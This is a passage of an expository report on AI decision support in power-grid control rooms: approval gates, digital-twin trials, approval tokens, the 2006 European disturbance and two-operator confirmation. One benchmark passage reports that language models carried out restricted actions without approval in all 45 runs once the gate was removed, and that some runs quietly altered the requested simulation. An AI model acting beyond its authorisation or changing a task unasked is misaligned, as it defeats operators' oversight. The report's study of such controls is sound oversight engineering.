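### Adapting to the time available

Operators can't respond to the plans GridOptions offers, for instance by telling it that a substation is unavailable and asking for a new search. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) propose a two-way arrangement that changes with the time left. They based it on two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked.

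A day ahead, the operator has plenty of time, but forecasts disagree. She picks two that differ, asks the software for plans for each, and has it test every plan against the other forecast. She does not have to commit to a plan yet. On the day, the forecasts are closer together. She fixes the part of a plan she is sure of, such as the layout of one substation, and asks the software to work out the rest. This way, she builds up a series of steps that she can take one at a time if conditions get worse.

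After an unexpected outage, operators have no time for such exchanges. The operator gives the software a region and a time limit, for example five minutes, and it searches for plans within those limits. She then chooses one.

This has an advantage over a finished recommendation because the operator has to think about the problem to set the boundaries of the search before she sees an answer. It also adds a new risk, because if she misjudges where the trouble is, the software will find the best plan for the wrong region. Koster and colleagues built a prototype screen for this but report no test of it with operators, so its effect on speed or errors is unknown.

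### What the screen has to show

Consider again the line that tripped at 14:00 and left its neighbour 30 minutes from trouble. If the screen shows only "move 80 MW from west to east" and a button, the operator has almost nothing to judge. She could do much more with a comparison like this one, in which the figures are invented:

| | Do nothing | Move 80 MW | Open a busbar coupler |
|---|---|---|---|
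| Loading of the strained line at 14:30 | 115% | 90% | 84% |
| Worst N-1 loading | 131% | 96% | 91% |
| Worst N-1 loading with 10% more wind | 138% | 99% | 122% |
| Last Time To Decide | – | 14:10 | 14:25 |

Opening the coupler looks best on the forecast alone, and it leaves the operator more time. With slightly more wind it becomes a poor choice, like the minority of the 2023 agent's actions that backfired. A ranked list without the third row would put this riskier option first.

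The "do nothing" column matters because waiting is sometimes the right choice. Koster found that operators did not act on some overloads when they expected the weather or electricity prices to resolve them. GridOptions includes the default layout, with all couplers closed, among the strategies operators can compare hour by hour.

Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, want operators to see flows before any action, after switching, and after switching plus redispatch. Otherwise the accompanying redispatch can mask an ineffective switching step. They also want drawings of each substation before and after the change. Their prototype does not yet show flows under the worst outage, the case an operator most needs to see.

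A single time stamp cannot show how old the data are, because measurements may be seconds old while the forecast is two hours old and the list of equipment under repair dates from the previous evening. In the earlier example, the proposal was dangerous because the data omitted a transformer outage, yet fresh measurements from elsewhere on the grid would have made the screen look up to date.

The screen should also list what the software has not checked. Gardner and colleagues identified 14 constraints on switching, of which an optimiser could directly include only four. The rest include short-circuit currents, the order of switching steps, staff availability and the needs of grid restoration. In their case study, the optimiser's 12-hour plan contained 76 switching actions, which they did not expect operators to accept. Much of the switching came from alternating between two similar layouts.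 Keeping one layout for the last seven hours raised the cost measure by at most 0.5 per cent. *InnOpTEM*, a German research project, likewise concluded that operators still have to check proposals extensively before using them.

### What operators think

TenneT's operators were used to software that points out problems, and they moderately trust software that also offers solutions. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) questioned all eight senior operators who used GridOptions, which offers solutions, and found a group trust score of 69 out of 100. The operators had little familiarity with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but were positive about its potential to support their work.

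All eight participants completed a set of guided tasks, four without difficulty. Two others needed help only with the substation drawings, which show exactly which switches to operate. When researchers later recorded three operators using the tool freely, the operators sometimes skipped those drawings because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping the drawings saves time when the plan is familiar, but an operator who does so could miss a changed detail.

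The same three operators rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and its workload at zero. The researchers had picked two of them for their excellent results in the guided tasks. The workload rating also suggests that the tasks were easy, and operators facing several faults at once might rate the tool differently.

Operators may want to check a tool even when they like it. Koster observed that operators moved between systems to confirm both the software's output and their own choice before acting, because they would bear the responsibility. The user study could not test how well such checking works with GridOptions, because none of its tasks included a poor suggestion.

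## Approval gates between a recommendation and a command

TenneT's operators checked the software's output because they would be responsible for the result. An approval gate does not depend on that motive, because it blocks a proposed action from reaching the equipment until the action has passed. A complete gate has nine steps. The AI writes its proposal as a structured command. The gate checks the command's form, tests it on a digital twin and shows the operator the result. If the operator explicitly approves the command, the gate checks that the grid has not changed in the meantime and sends the command. It then waits for confirmation from the field and writes a log entry.

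SCADA systems already handle the sending and confirmation of commands. Two research prototypes from 2026 cover most of the other steps, but neither covers them all, so the evidence concerns only parts of an approval gate.

### A command that software can check

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 500 MW, carry 1,200 MW into a city. One trips, and the other two carry 600 MW each. The AI proposes cutting the transfer to 950 MW by raising output at power plants in the city and lowering it elsewhere.

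Software can't test an instruction such as "reduce imports to the city", which leaves out which plants should change and by how much. A structured command has fixed fields for the type of action, the equipment and the value. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) treats what the model writes as a command only if it is one of four actions: changing a generator's output, opening a line, shedding a stated fraction of the load at one point, or doing nothing.

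The check of form then confirms that the equipment exists, every field has an entry and the values are possible. When Mylonas and colleagues switched off the equivalent check in their assistant for the Greek grid, 18 of 36 malformed requests reached execution. A command to open the wrong line can still pass this check, so the gate also has to work out what the command would do.

### The trial on the digital twin

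Rafy's gate combines both checks in one release rule:

G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] × 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S]

Here x is the present state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f̂ is the twin's prediction of the state after the action, and S is the set of safe states. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if false, so G is 1 only if both are true. In a safe state, the grid is still connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and load shedding stays below two caps, one for the total and one for critical customers. If G is 0, the gate sends nothing. It lists the limits the action would break and refers the case to an operator or a separately certified controller.

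To predict the flows, the twin uses the DC approximation, this time for the whole grid at once:

p = AᵀBAθ

f = BAθ

The vector p contains the net power fed in at each point of the grid, and θ contains the voltage angles. The matrix A records which points each line connects, and B contains each line's susceptance, which is 1/x in the single-line formula. The gate calculates p from the measured loads and the proposed generator settings. It solves the first equation for θ, then uses the result in the second to get the flow f on every line. On Rafy's test grid, with 14 points and 20 lines, the whole check typically took 0.18 milliseconds. A national grid is far larger and a full AC calculation is slower, but the arithmetic is unlikely to delay an operator.

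In the example, the two remaining lines are identical, so they share the 950 MW equally and carry 475 MW each. That is below 500 MW, and the gate would release the command. The same command fails if the ratings in the twin are wrong, or if the gate also requires N-1 security:

| Condition | Flow on a line | Limit | Result | Highest transfer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings are 500 MW and both lines stay in service | 475 MW | 500 MW | Pass | 1,000 MW |
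| True ratings are 400 MW | 475 MW | 400 MW | Fail | 800 MW |
| The grid must withstand the loss of one more line | 950 MW | 500 MW | Fail | 500 MW |

The gate can't detect the error in the second row, because the twin contains the wrong number. The third row depends on what the gate's designers chose to test. Rafy's safe set covers only the state right after the action, with no further outage, so his gate would pass the cut to 950 MW. An operator might sensibly approve it too, as a first step that stops the lines overheating, provided she knows she still has to get down to 500 MW before the N-1 deadline. A gate that shows only "pass" would hide this from her, but requiring N-1 security at every step would be worse, because it would block the first 250 MW of relief.

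Rafy tested how often wrong data let unsafe commands through. In a first experiment, the same model both judged the commands and decided afterwards which had been unsafe, and no unsafe command passed. As Rafy acknowledges, this shows only that the program applied its own rule correctly. The second experiment is more informative. The gate kept its original model, but the loads or ratings of the "real" grid differed from it, over 1,000 proposals at each level of error. The figures are the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate accepted:

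| Error in the gate's data | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load measurements too high or too low by up to this much | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| True line ratings below the modelled ones by this much | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Load errors did less damage than rating errors because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while the rating errors all went in the same direction. Real ratings can be wrong in this way, as FirstEnergy's were in 2003. Load errors matter more in the three-line example than in Rafy's grid because there is only one transfer, so no other error can offset a mistake in it. If the measurements understate that transfer by 60 MW, each line carries 505 MW after the cut.

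The percentages don't transfer to a real control room. Rafy used a small textbook grid with invented ratings and tested one action at a time, without voltage limits, cascading failures or outdated records of which lines were in service. In a real control room, an error shared by all the ratings is probably still more dangerous than scattered measurement errors of the same size.

The gate never rejected a safe command in these tests, which suggests it could be stricter. It could accept flows only up to 80 per cent of the modelled rating. In the example, that would lower the limit to 400 MW and the highest permitted transfer to 800 MW, which is right if the true ratings are 20 per cent below the modelled ones. If the modelled ratings are correct, the gate would refuse a safe command while two lines overheat. Grid companies have to consider both cases when they choose the margin, and they probably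 need a different margin for emergencies.

Control room software needs a separate rule for missing data. Mylonas and colleagues' software never replaces a missing measurement with zero, and it reports a result as unavailable if the simulation fails to reach a solution. Without such a rule, a program might report after a failed simulation that it found no violations, which would be true but very misleading.

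A gate provides no independent assurance when it relies on the same faulty data as the AI, as Xia points out in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026).

### What the operator sees and approves

The operator should see the exact command the gate will send, with the results of the trial beside it. A language model that summarizes these results may misquote them. Mylonas and colleagues prevent this by not letting the model write numbers. The model refers to each result by a label, and the software fills in the value with its unit, time and source. If the model types a figure itself, the software withholds the answer.

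In 11 of 310 ordinary requests, the model returned a correct number but for the wrong data or settings, such as solar output instead of wind, or the hour next to the one requested. The label on the screen showed what the model had looked up, so an attentive operator could have noticed the mistake.

For approval, the software uses a token, a digital permit for one action. When the model proposes a restricted action, the software suspends it and creates a token, and the action runs only if the operator confirms it in a separate prompt. Typing "yes" in the chat does not count. The token has several restrictions:

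- It works once. If two requests try to use it at the same moment, only one succeeds.
- It belongs to one user and one session, so a colleague at another desk can't use it by accident.
- It covers one tool with one set of arguments. If control commands worked this way, a token for a transfer of 950 MW could not release one of 1,050 MW.
- It expires, by default after 300 seconds.

The default token life of five minutes is a compromise that will not suit every command. In the earlier example, the operator had from 14:02 to 14:10 to approve a redispatch. A default token would have expired at 14:07, and she would have needed a new one to approve it in the last three minutes. It would make more sense to set the expiry by the Last Time To Decide, with a shorter limit when flows are changing quickly.

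Mylonas and colleagues ran their benchmark with four language models, 354 runs each. In all 1,416 runs, the software used only permitted tools, stayed within its step limit and carried out no restricted action without approval. Every number it delivered came from the underlying calculations. When the researchers removed the whole layer, the unapproved actions described earlier occurred in all 45 runs that required approval. Switching off only the approval step had the same effect in those 45 runs, which is good evidence that the protection came from the gate rather than the model's own behavior.

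The 1,416 runs are a weaker test of approval than the total suggests, because only 180 of them involved an action that needed it. With no failures in n runs, the lowest success rate consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence is:

0.05^(1/n)

For n = 180 this is 98.35 per cent, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 61. That figure assumes the runs were independent, but many of them repeated the same tasks.

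The restricted tools were also fairly harmless. One simulates the loss of a line, the other two start forecasts, and none of them switches equipment. A test program, rather than a person, played the operator and gave the approvals. The benchmark therefore shows that the gate can hold an action until it is approved, but does not test whether people approve the right actions.

In three runs, the user asked for a simulation with two lines out, and the model proposed one with a single line out. The gate correctly held each proposal for approval, but only a person who compared it with the original request would have seen the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room simulation to test whether operators catch a related error, in which the model reads the wrong data.

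With one user, requests took about two seconds, nearly all of it spent running the language model, and the gate's own checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds. In a control room, the operator would take far longer than two seconds to read and think.

### A fresh check before sending

The grid keeps changing while the operator reads. Suppose demand in the city rises by 100 MW before she approves the cut. The same changes in generation now leave a transfer of 1,050 MW, or 525 MW on each line, so the command that passed the trial a few minutes ago would now fail.

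An approval token guarantees that the command stays the same, but the grid can still change after approval. The gate therefore has to read the breaker positions and flows again just before it sends the command, and repeat the trial. If a line has tripped or a flow would now exceed its limit, the gate should cancel the approval and show the operator the new result.

The fresh check has to tolerate small changes in flow, because flows change constantly and a gate that cancelled an approval each time would never send a command. A workable rule might ignore changes in flow as long as all limits still hold, but always return the decision to the operator if a breaker near the action has opened or closed. The prototypes offer little guidance here. Rafy's gate checks a single snapshot, with no human pause between the trial and the release, and Mylonas and colleagues tie the token to the tool and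 its arguments but not to the state of the grid.

### Select-before-operate

Once the gate releases a command, SCADA has to deliver it under rules set by communication standards, mainly IEC 61850 for substation equipment and DNP3 for the link between a control centre and its remote units. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*, a software manual, a sender has to follow one of several set procedures to open a switch, rather than simply writing "open" into it.

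Under direct control, a single message operates the equipment, while select-before-operate requires two. The first selects a breaker, and the device reserves it if it is available. The second tells the device to operate the breaker. According to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*, no one else can operate the same equipment while the selection lasts. The two steps protect against a garbled or stray message, and against two control desks sending opposite commands to one breaker. On the operator's screen, they usually appear as two clicks, one to choose the breaker and one to execute the command.

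The same person makes both clicks with the same idea of what should happen, so the second is not an independent check on the first. An operator who confuses two breakers with similar names will select the wrong one and then operate it. The pause between clicks may help her notice a slip of the mouse, but it does not help if she has misread the switching plan or is working from a wrong diagram.

The standard rules out splitting the two messages between two people at separate systems. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* specifies that only the client that made the selection can continue, and that the device rejects requests from all others. A client is a connected program, so the device cannot identify the person using it. It would accept two clicks from one operator, one click each from two operators at the same workstation, or two messages from an AI with no person involved.

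A second person's approval therefore has to come before the selection. Timing is another reason for this order. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) describes how, in DNP3, the remote unit limits the time between the first message and the second and handles only one such sequence at a time. AVEVA's software also stops requesting readings from that unit while a selection is pending. If a colleague had to approve between the two messages, the operators would be waiting for a decision without fresh measurements from the place they were about to switch.

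### Confirmation from the field, and the log

After the device has acted, the control room needs to know whether the command succeeded. IEC 61850 has an option called "enhanced security", in which the device sends a closing message that reports the result. The name has confused many people. NettedAutomation (2015), a blog on the standard, points out that the option has nothing to do with cyber security and suggests "Control with Confirmed Feedback" as a better name.

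Oracle's *OPC UA Control Over ICCP Devices* covers ICCP, a protocol that control centres use to exchange data and commands. Unless the connection supports an optional part of the protocol, the sender learns only whether the other side received the command. An operator who assumes that a received command has been carried out may continue to the next switching step while the breaker is still in its old position.

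Even a genuine confirmation shows only that the equipment operated, not that the command achieved its purpose. A breaker can report that it has closed while the overload it was meant to relieve gets worse. In the three-line example, the operator should wait until the measured flow on both lines has fallen to about 475 MW, and the gate can show the predicted value next to the measured one. A large difference would be a warning that the twin is wrong before anyone relies on it for the next step.

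The log has to connect the recommendation, its approval and the command. Under IEC 61850, each command carries a code for its origin. Codes 1 to 3 mean a human operator at the equipment bay, in the substation or at a remote control centre, and codes 4 to 6 mean an automatic command from the same three places. *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* (Corna and Oliveira, 2025) explains these codes in detail. The device can also report whether it accepted or blocked a command, and why.

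This is useful but not sufficient for commands that an AI proposed. The code depends on how engineers configured the sending system. If an operator approves an AI's proposal in SCADA, the device will therefore normally record it as a remote operator's command, the same as one she devised herself. The code also doesn't enforce approval. In the access rules that Corna and Oliveira set out, a device that accepts operators' commands from the control centre also accepts automatic ones from there. Only the gate's own log can link the AI's proposal to the trial result, the approval and the command that followed.

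Mylonas and colleagues record the use of a token and the completion of the action as separate events, so an investigator can find actions that someone approved but that never finished. Rafy adds protection against later changes to the log:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ)

The function H turns the new record rₜ and the previous fingerprint hₜ₋₁ into a new fingerprint hₜ. If someone edits an old record, all later fingerprints stop matching, so anyone who kept a trusted copy of one can detect the edit. A log like this would have shown whether FirstEnergy's operators wrote their conflicting entries at the time or afterwards.

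### What operators calculated before the 2006 disturbance

On 4 November 2006, German operators split the European grid with a switching action at Landesbergen that they had not first tested on a model. The official account is the *Final Report* by UCTE, the association that then represented continental Europe's grid companies.

The trouble began with a ship. A yard wanted to move the Norwegian Pearl down the river Ems to the North Sea, and asked the grid company E.ON Netz to switch off the Conneforde–Diele line, a 380-kV connection with two circuits, for the passage. The companies planned this properly for 1 a.m. on 5 November. Then the yard asked to bring it forward by three hours, and the checks became thinner with each decision:

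| Time | Decision | Calculation beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| By late October | Switch the line off at 01:00 on 5 November | E.ON Netz and its neighbours RWE TSO and TenneT each ran an N-1 analysis and found their grids secure |
| 3 November, about 12:00 | Bring it forward to 22:00 on 4 November | UCTE's account is contradictory; the neighbours did not yet know |
| 4 November, about 21:30 | Switch the line off | E.ON Netz calculated flows but judged N-1 security by experience; RWE TSO ran an N-1 analysis for its own grid |
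| 4 November, 22:10 | Join the busbars at Landesbergen | None |

The report gives two conflicting accounts of the second decision and doesn't resolve them. One chapter mentions a new analysis that found no violation of the N-1 rule. A later chapter, which analyses the causes, states that E.ON Netz did not think a contingency analysis was necessary and made only an estimate from experience. E.ON Netz told its neighbours about the new time only at 19:00 on the day itself, and the forecast it had sent to other grid companies the evening before did not include the outage.

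E.ON Netz's rules required its operators to check N-1 security before they opened the line, but its control centre had no software that did this automatically from live data. The operators opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39, and warnings about high flows on other lines followed at once. UCTE's investigators later found through simulation that the grid was no longer N-1 secure once the circuits were open. Losing either of two other lines would have immediately tripped the heavily loaded line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf.

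That line connected E.ON Netz with RWE TSO. Its relays were set to trip it at 3,000 amperes (A) at the Landesbergen end but at 2,100 A at RWE TSO's end. E.ON Netz said its operators had not known about the lower setting. RWE TSO said it had supplied the value years earlier and had mentioned its settings again by telephone that evening.

For almost half an hour, E.ON Netz saw no urgent need to redispatch. Then the flow on the line rose by about 100 MW between 22:05 and 22:07, and at 22:08 RWE TSO called to ask for immediate action. Redispatch would have taken at least 15 minutes, and German rules required operators to try switching measures first. The operators estimated that joining the busbars would reduce the current on the line by about 80 A, and they joined them at 22:10. The line tripped, and according to the investigators' simulation, joining the busbars had raised the current by 67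 A.

A trial on a digital twin would have shown the operators that the current would rise, but it might not have stopped the command. If the twin had contained only E.ON Netz's own limits, which allowed up to 2,550 A for an hour, the release rule could have passed the coupling even though the true trip setting was well below that. This is the same kind of error as the optimistic ratings in Rafy's experiment. The operators would have needed to see the current with and without the action, not just a "pass".

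Refusing the coupling would not have made the grid safe either. UCTE declined to count the coupling as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure and a small change in flow could have tripped the line. A gate would have been more useful at 21:38, before the operators opened the Conneforde–Diele line, because they could still have postponed the ship or arranged redispatch first. UCTE recommended that grid companies run regular N-1 simulations on live data and check their remedies by calculation.

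RWE TSO and TenneT both agreed at about 21:30 that E.ON Netz could open the line, because each expected its own grid to remain secure. But RWE TSO's analysis did not include failures on E.ON Netz's grid, and no UCTE rule defined how far beyond its own lines a company had to check.

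## How two-operator confirmation is organised

Extra approvals help little if each person checks something different, as the three companies did in 2006, or if everyone accepts the same mistaken figure. A rule for two-operator confirmation must therefore specify what the second operator checks, with what information, and whether they do so before learning the first operator's opinion. Other industries settled these questions long ago, though often to guard against a different danger.

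### Four ways to use two people

In a launch centre for American Minuteman missiles, two officers compare a launch order with a sealed code and then turn two keys at the same time. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. This prevents one officer from launching a missile by accident or out of malice, but the crew checks only whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. Two grid operators who confirmed only that a command came from the approved AI software would likewise leave the command's merits unchecked.

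Computer security uses two-person confirmation for similar reasons. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, lists dual authorization as a defence against insider threats and suggests rotating authorization duties among staff to make collusion harder.

Banks divide the work differently, with one employee entering a payment and another releasing it. This makes fraud harder and catches typing errors, but the second employee sees a finished entry and can release it without working out what the amount should be.

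The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for nuclear and other hazardous facilities, focuses more on honest mistakes. In concurrent dual verification, one of the two methods it describes, the operator and the verifier independently identify the component and agree on the action, and the verifier then watches the operator carry it out. Facilities use this method when checking afterwards would be too late, for example when a wrongly placed electrical bypass could set off a safety system.

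In independent verification, the verifier stays away during the work, then goes through the procedure alone and inspects the result. This is the guide's preferred method where possible. Someone who watches a colleague read the procedure, check the label and operate the valve will naturally assume she did it correctly, even if she misread the label.

| Form | Long-standing use | Main target | What it tends to miss |
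|---|---|---|---|
| Two people act together | Nuclear weapons | One person acting without authority | A genuine order that is a bad idea |
| One proposes, one authorises | Banking | Fraud and entry errors | A plausible but wrong entry |
| One acts, one watches | Nuclear facilities, substations | Operating the wrong device | Mistakes in the plan both people follow |
| Independent verification | Nuclear facilities | Misread labels and procedures | Harm done before the check |

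Independent verification after a grid command is carried out is of limited use, because a breaker acts in a fraction of a second and a cascade may follow. The closest precedent for checking an AI's proposal is the calculation reactor staff make before a startup to estimate the control-rod position at which the chain reaction will sustain itself. In at least two cases, staff did not notice errors in this estimate until the startup was under way, and they had to shut the reactors down. The U.S. Department of Energy then required two independent calculations. If a computer program does the calculation, two people must determine its inputs independently, and a manager must reconcile any differences before the startup.

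In a control room, the second operator would check the outages and line ratings behind a proposal before anyone sends the command. Rerunning the same software on the same data would add nothing to this check.

Not every control system supports a second approval. IEC 62443, an international security standard for industrial control systems, requires dual approval only at the highest of its four security levels. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) does not include dual approval in any of its three standard sets of controls, even the one for high-impact systems. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a table that compares the SCADA product with the standard, marks dual approval as "Fail". A grid company using such a product would have to enforce the second approval elsewhere, for instance in an approval gate before SCADA.

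### Written orders and repeated instructions

Grid companies already involve two people in much of their switching. For planned work, an operator writes a switching order, a numbered list of each device and its intended position. The sequence matters because a disconnector, a switch that leaves a visible gap in a circuit, usually cannot interrupt a heavy current safely, so the breaker has to open first. A colleague can check the whole list in advance, without time pressure.

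When the steps involve field staff, the operator gives them instructions by radio or telephone. SnoPUD's *Communications*, part of the switching manual of a public utility in Washington State, makes radio the main channel for switching and allows the telephone only if the radio doesn't work at the site. The utility records both channels, and its staff must use three-part communication for operating instructions.

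NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4) sets out a three-part exchange. The issuer gives the instruction, the receiver repeats it in the same or similar words, and the issuer confirms it or gives it again. If the receiver doesn't answer or doesn't understand, the issuer must take another action. Companies must also specify the names they use for equipment at the boundary with other companies, so that two control rooms don't use the same name for different lines.

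The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved this standard in 2015. Its order, *Communications Reliability Standards*, also noted the standard's requirements for training and yearly assessment. Some in the industry had objected to earlier drafts. In comments collected by NERC (2013), one respondent warned that having to repeat an instruction could make a precarious situation worse. The final standard is still strictest in emergencies, when omitting the repetition is itself a violation, and counts as a severe one if a cascading failure results.

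Three-part communication mainly catches mishearing. If an operator orders the wrong breaker opened, the receiver can repeat the order correctly and then open the wrong breaker. The receiver may object, but the protocol does not require him to check whether the instruction is right. It also covers only spoken instructions from one person to another, so it does not apply when an operator clicks on a breaker in SCADA.

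In Chinese practice, a supervisor usually oversees the operator during switching. An operation ticket, the equivalent of a switching order, lists the steps. The supervisor reads out a step, the operator repeats it while pointing to the device, and the operator acts only after the supervisor confirms. Training covers the paperwork as well as the switching. *水电站运行实习技能训练手册* (马, 李 and 丁, 2018), a manual for trainees at a hydropower station, includes filling in operation tickets correctly among the skills to learn.

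Having a supervisor read out each step on the ticket and the operator repeat it resembles concurrent dual verification, and should be good at stopping an operator who has walked up to the wrong cabinet. However, both people follow the same ticket, so if its author listed the wrong line, the supervisor will read out the mistake and the operator will repeat it. This weakness would matter more with AI-written switching plans, because the two people may be carefully executing a plan that neither of them devised.

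### Two people or two position signals

Engineers also use the term "dual confirmation" for a check that involves no second person. After a switch moves, the control system accepts the new position only if two signals agree, for example one from a contact in the drive mechanism and another from a sensor on the moving arm.

The check is worthwhile because a single signal can be wrong. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that faults in sensors, transmission or displays have made position lights show the wrong state, sometimes for a long time before anyone noticed. Process measurements can mislead too. A circuit with another supply can show voltage even when the breaker being checked is open. The two signals should therefore not be vulnerable to the same fault. For example, two contacts on the same shaft may both be wrong if the shaft comes loose from the switch.

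Two correct signals show where the switch is, but not whether moving it helped. Automated switching can also pass this kind of dual confirmation at every step without any operator having approved the sequence. A grid company that reports using "dual confirmation" should therefore say whether it means two people or two sensors.

### A procedure for an AI's proposal

The procedure below combines rules from nuclear facilities, computer security and grid communication with the approval gate described earlier. Nobody has tested this combination in a control room.

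In the earlier example, a line trips at 14:00, and its neighbour will be in trouble by 14:30. At 14:02, the AI proposes opening a busbar coupler, which takes five minutes, so the Last Time To Decide is 14:25. The company requires two approvals because the step could overload lines elsewhere if the wind picks up. As before, the software's model omits a transformer that a repair crew took out of service that morning.

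| Time | First operator | Second operator | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Sees the overload, the proposal, the alternatives and the trial results | Sees the overload, the exact command and live measurements | Fixes the wording of the command |
| 14:02–14:07 | Judges the proposal | Checks outages and ratings in records the AI did not use | Keeps each verdict hidden from the other operator |
| 14:07 | Sees both verdicts | Sees both verdicts | After two approvals, repeats the trial and sends the command |
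| 14:19 | Starts on the fallback if her colleague has not begun his check | | Warns that time for a second check has run out |
| 14:25 | | | Cancels any unused approval |

The second operator doesn't see the AI's explanation or his colleague's verdict until he has given his own. Otherwise he might look for reasons to agree, much as a verifier who watches a colleague tends to assume she is right. Working out his own remedy before seeing the proposal would be better still. That is realistic for a next-day plan, but during a live overload it could use up most of the time the software has saved. Checking the inputs separately is a compromise, and it is enough in this case because he can see from the repair log that the transformer is out.

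The screen could prompt both operators for a short reason, such as "outage list checked" or "rating out of date", whether they approve or reject a proposal, so that rejecting it stays as easy as approving it.

Each operator also has to approve under their own login. With a shared login, one person could give both approvals from two screens. NIST observes that operators in many industrial control rooms stay logged in at all times because the system has to run continuously. Logging out and in again would interrupt monitoring, so the gate could require a badge and a code for the approval alone, and reject a second approval from the same person.

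Both approvals must refer to the same command and the same trial. If the first operator changes the command after her colleague has approved it, both operators start again. The tokens described earlier can enforce this, with one for each operator. The two tokens should expire together, because adding a new approval to an old one would suggest that two people had judged the current state of the grid when only one had.

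The time limit follows from the Last Time To Decide. If a check takes five minutes, and the final trial and sending take one, the second operator has to start by:

14:25 − 5 minutes − 1 minute = 14:19

If the second operator hasn't started by then, the gate must not treat his silence as consent. The NERC rule for spoken instructions is a good model, since it has the issuer take an alternative action when there is no response. Here the first operator might call a third colleague earlier, or prepare to shed load. The company has to choose the fallback beforehand, because an operator still looking for one at 14:25 has run out of time.

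A command should not go ahead while the two operators disagree about it. The U.S. Department of Energy tells a verifier who finds a discrepancy to stop and notify a supervisor, who checks the facts. The verifier is told not to correct the discrepancy because the mistake may be the verifier's own. In a control room, the second operator would likewise have no power to edit the command and send a different version. If the operators disagreed about a transformer, the shift supervisor would look it up rather than simply side with one of them.

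Staff at a nuclear facility can often leave a valve as it is while they resolve a disagreement, but an overloaded power line keeps heating in the meantime. When the second operator rejects the coupler step at 14:07, the shift has three minutes left to start a redispatch and 18 minutes to start another five-minute switching action. The supervisor's time to decide therefore also needs a limit, and a more cautious command needs to be ready in case the disagreement continues. That command would itself need the approvals appropriate to its risk.

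### When one operator may act alone

Security guidance warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous in an emergency. A guide on STIG Viewer (2012), a website that publishes US military security requirements, advises against dual authorization where safety demands an immediate response. NIST's more recent catalogue only tells organisations to consider that risk.

NIST describes an audited override, which lets people in specified roles bypass an access control under conditions set in advance, such as a threat to life. The system records each use. A control room could use such an override to let any operator on shift act without a second approval to shed load, disconnect a line that endangers someone, or switch off the AI software.

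The emergency override should apply only to a short list of protective actions that operators have practised. If declaring an emergency removed the second check from every command, operators would be most likely to send complicated AI-written switching plans unchecked when the software's data were least reliable. The AI should not be able to declare an emergency.

Operators also have to believe that they may use the exception. H2tools (2025), a hydrogen-safety website, describes a plant where pressure and temperature rose rapidly. The control-room operator had clear authority to shut down the process, and his training had covered this, but he felt that a supervisor should decide and did not act. An explosion injured several people and badly damaged the plant. A two-operator rule could strengthen this reluctance, because operators get used to needing someone else for important decisions. Drills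 in which one operator has to shed load alone would counteract it, as would the protection from punishment that the 2003 blackout inquiry recommended.

### No approval, one or two

Some commands don't need two approvals. The U.S. Department of Energy lets facilities exempt a component if putting it in the wrong position would not affect the system, or if operators would notice the error at once. The department doesn't accept a position light alone as proof of this, and a supervisor has to approve the exemption.

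For AI proposals, a workable rule can combine three things: whether operators can reverse the command before it does harm, how far the harm could spread, and how much time they have. This rule is also a construction:

- Require no approval at the time if the command stays within limits people set in advance and is both easy to reverse and local in effect. The same applies when no person could respond in time, as with protection relays.
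- Require one approval for other commands that are reversible and local.
- Require two if the command is hard to reverse or could affect a wide area, provided that both operators can finish checking before the Last Time To Decide. If they can't, require one and have a colleague review the decision afterwards.

The table applies the rule to five commands, with invented times:

| Command | Reversible before harm? | Possible reach | Time to decide | Approvals |
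|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 20 MW between plants, within preset limits | Yes | One corridor | 10 minutes | None |
| Connect a shunt reactor to lower a high voltage | Yes, within seconds | Local | 5 minutes | One |
| Open a busbar coupler while the grid is not N-1 secure | Perhaps not | Several regions | 23 minutes | Two |
| Energise a line after repairs | Not if someone is touching it | One site | Hours | Two |
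| Shed 1,000 MW to stop a slow cascade | No, customers lose power at once | A city | 3 minutes | One |

Energising the repaired line affects few people but needs two approvals, because a mistake could kill someone. The second person should confirm separately that the crew is clear. Load shedding harms far more people but needs only one approval, because operators have three minutes, which is too short for two careful checks, and a delay could turn a local problem into a blackout. If they had an hour, the same rule would require two approvals.

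The type of command is a poor guide, on its own, to how many approvals it needs. Joining two busbars is often a routine step that operators can reverse quickly, so a fixed list might assign it one approval, which would have been too few at Landesbergen in 2006. The approval gate should set the number of approvals from the present state of the grid, and raise it when the grid is no longer N-1 secure. But operators also tend to have little time in that state, as they did that evening at Landesbergen.

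### Night shifts and remote operators

Two-operator confirmation need not take much staff time on average. If a night shift handles six commands that need confirmation and each takes the second operator five minutes, the total is half an hour of a 12-hour shift. But commands come in clusters. Twelve proposals in one hour would occupy the second operator completely, and if the third operator on a small shift takes a break during that hour, nobody is left to answer alarms and telephone calls.

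A grid company can reduce the night shift's workload by moving planned switching to the day, or by approving complete switching orders before the night begins. Andersen and colleagues report that shifts overlap at the handover, so more people are briefly available. However, the operators are also busy telling their replacements what has happened, which makes it a difficult time for checks. The presentation also describes how fatigue makes people easier to distract and worse at telling things apart. Two operators near the end of the same night shift may both be too tired to notice a wrong line number.

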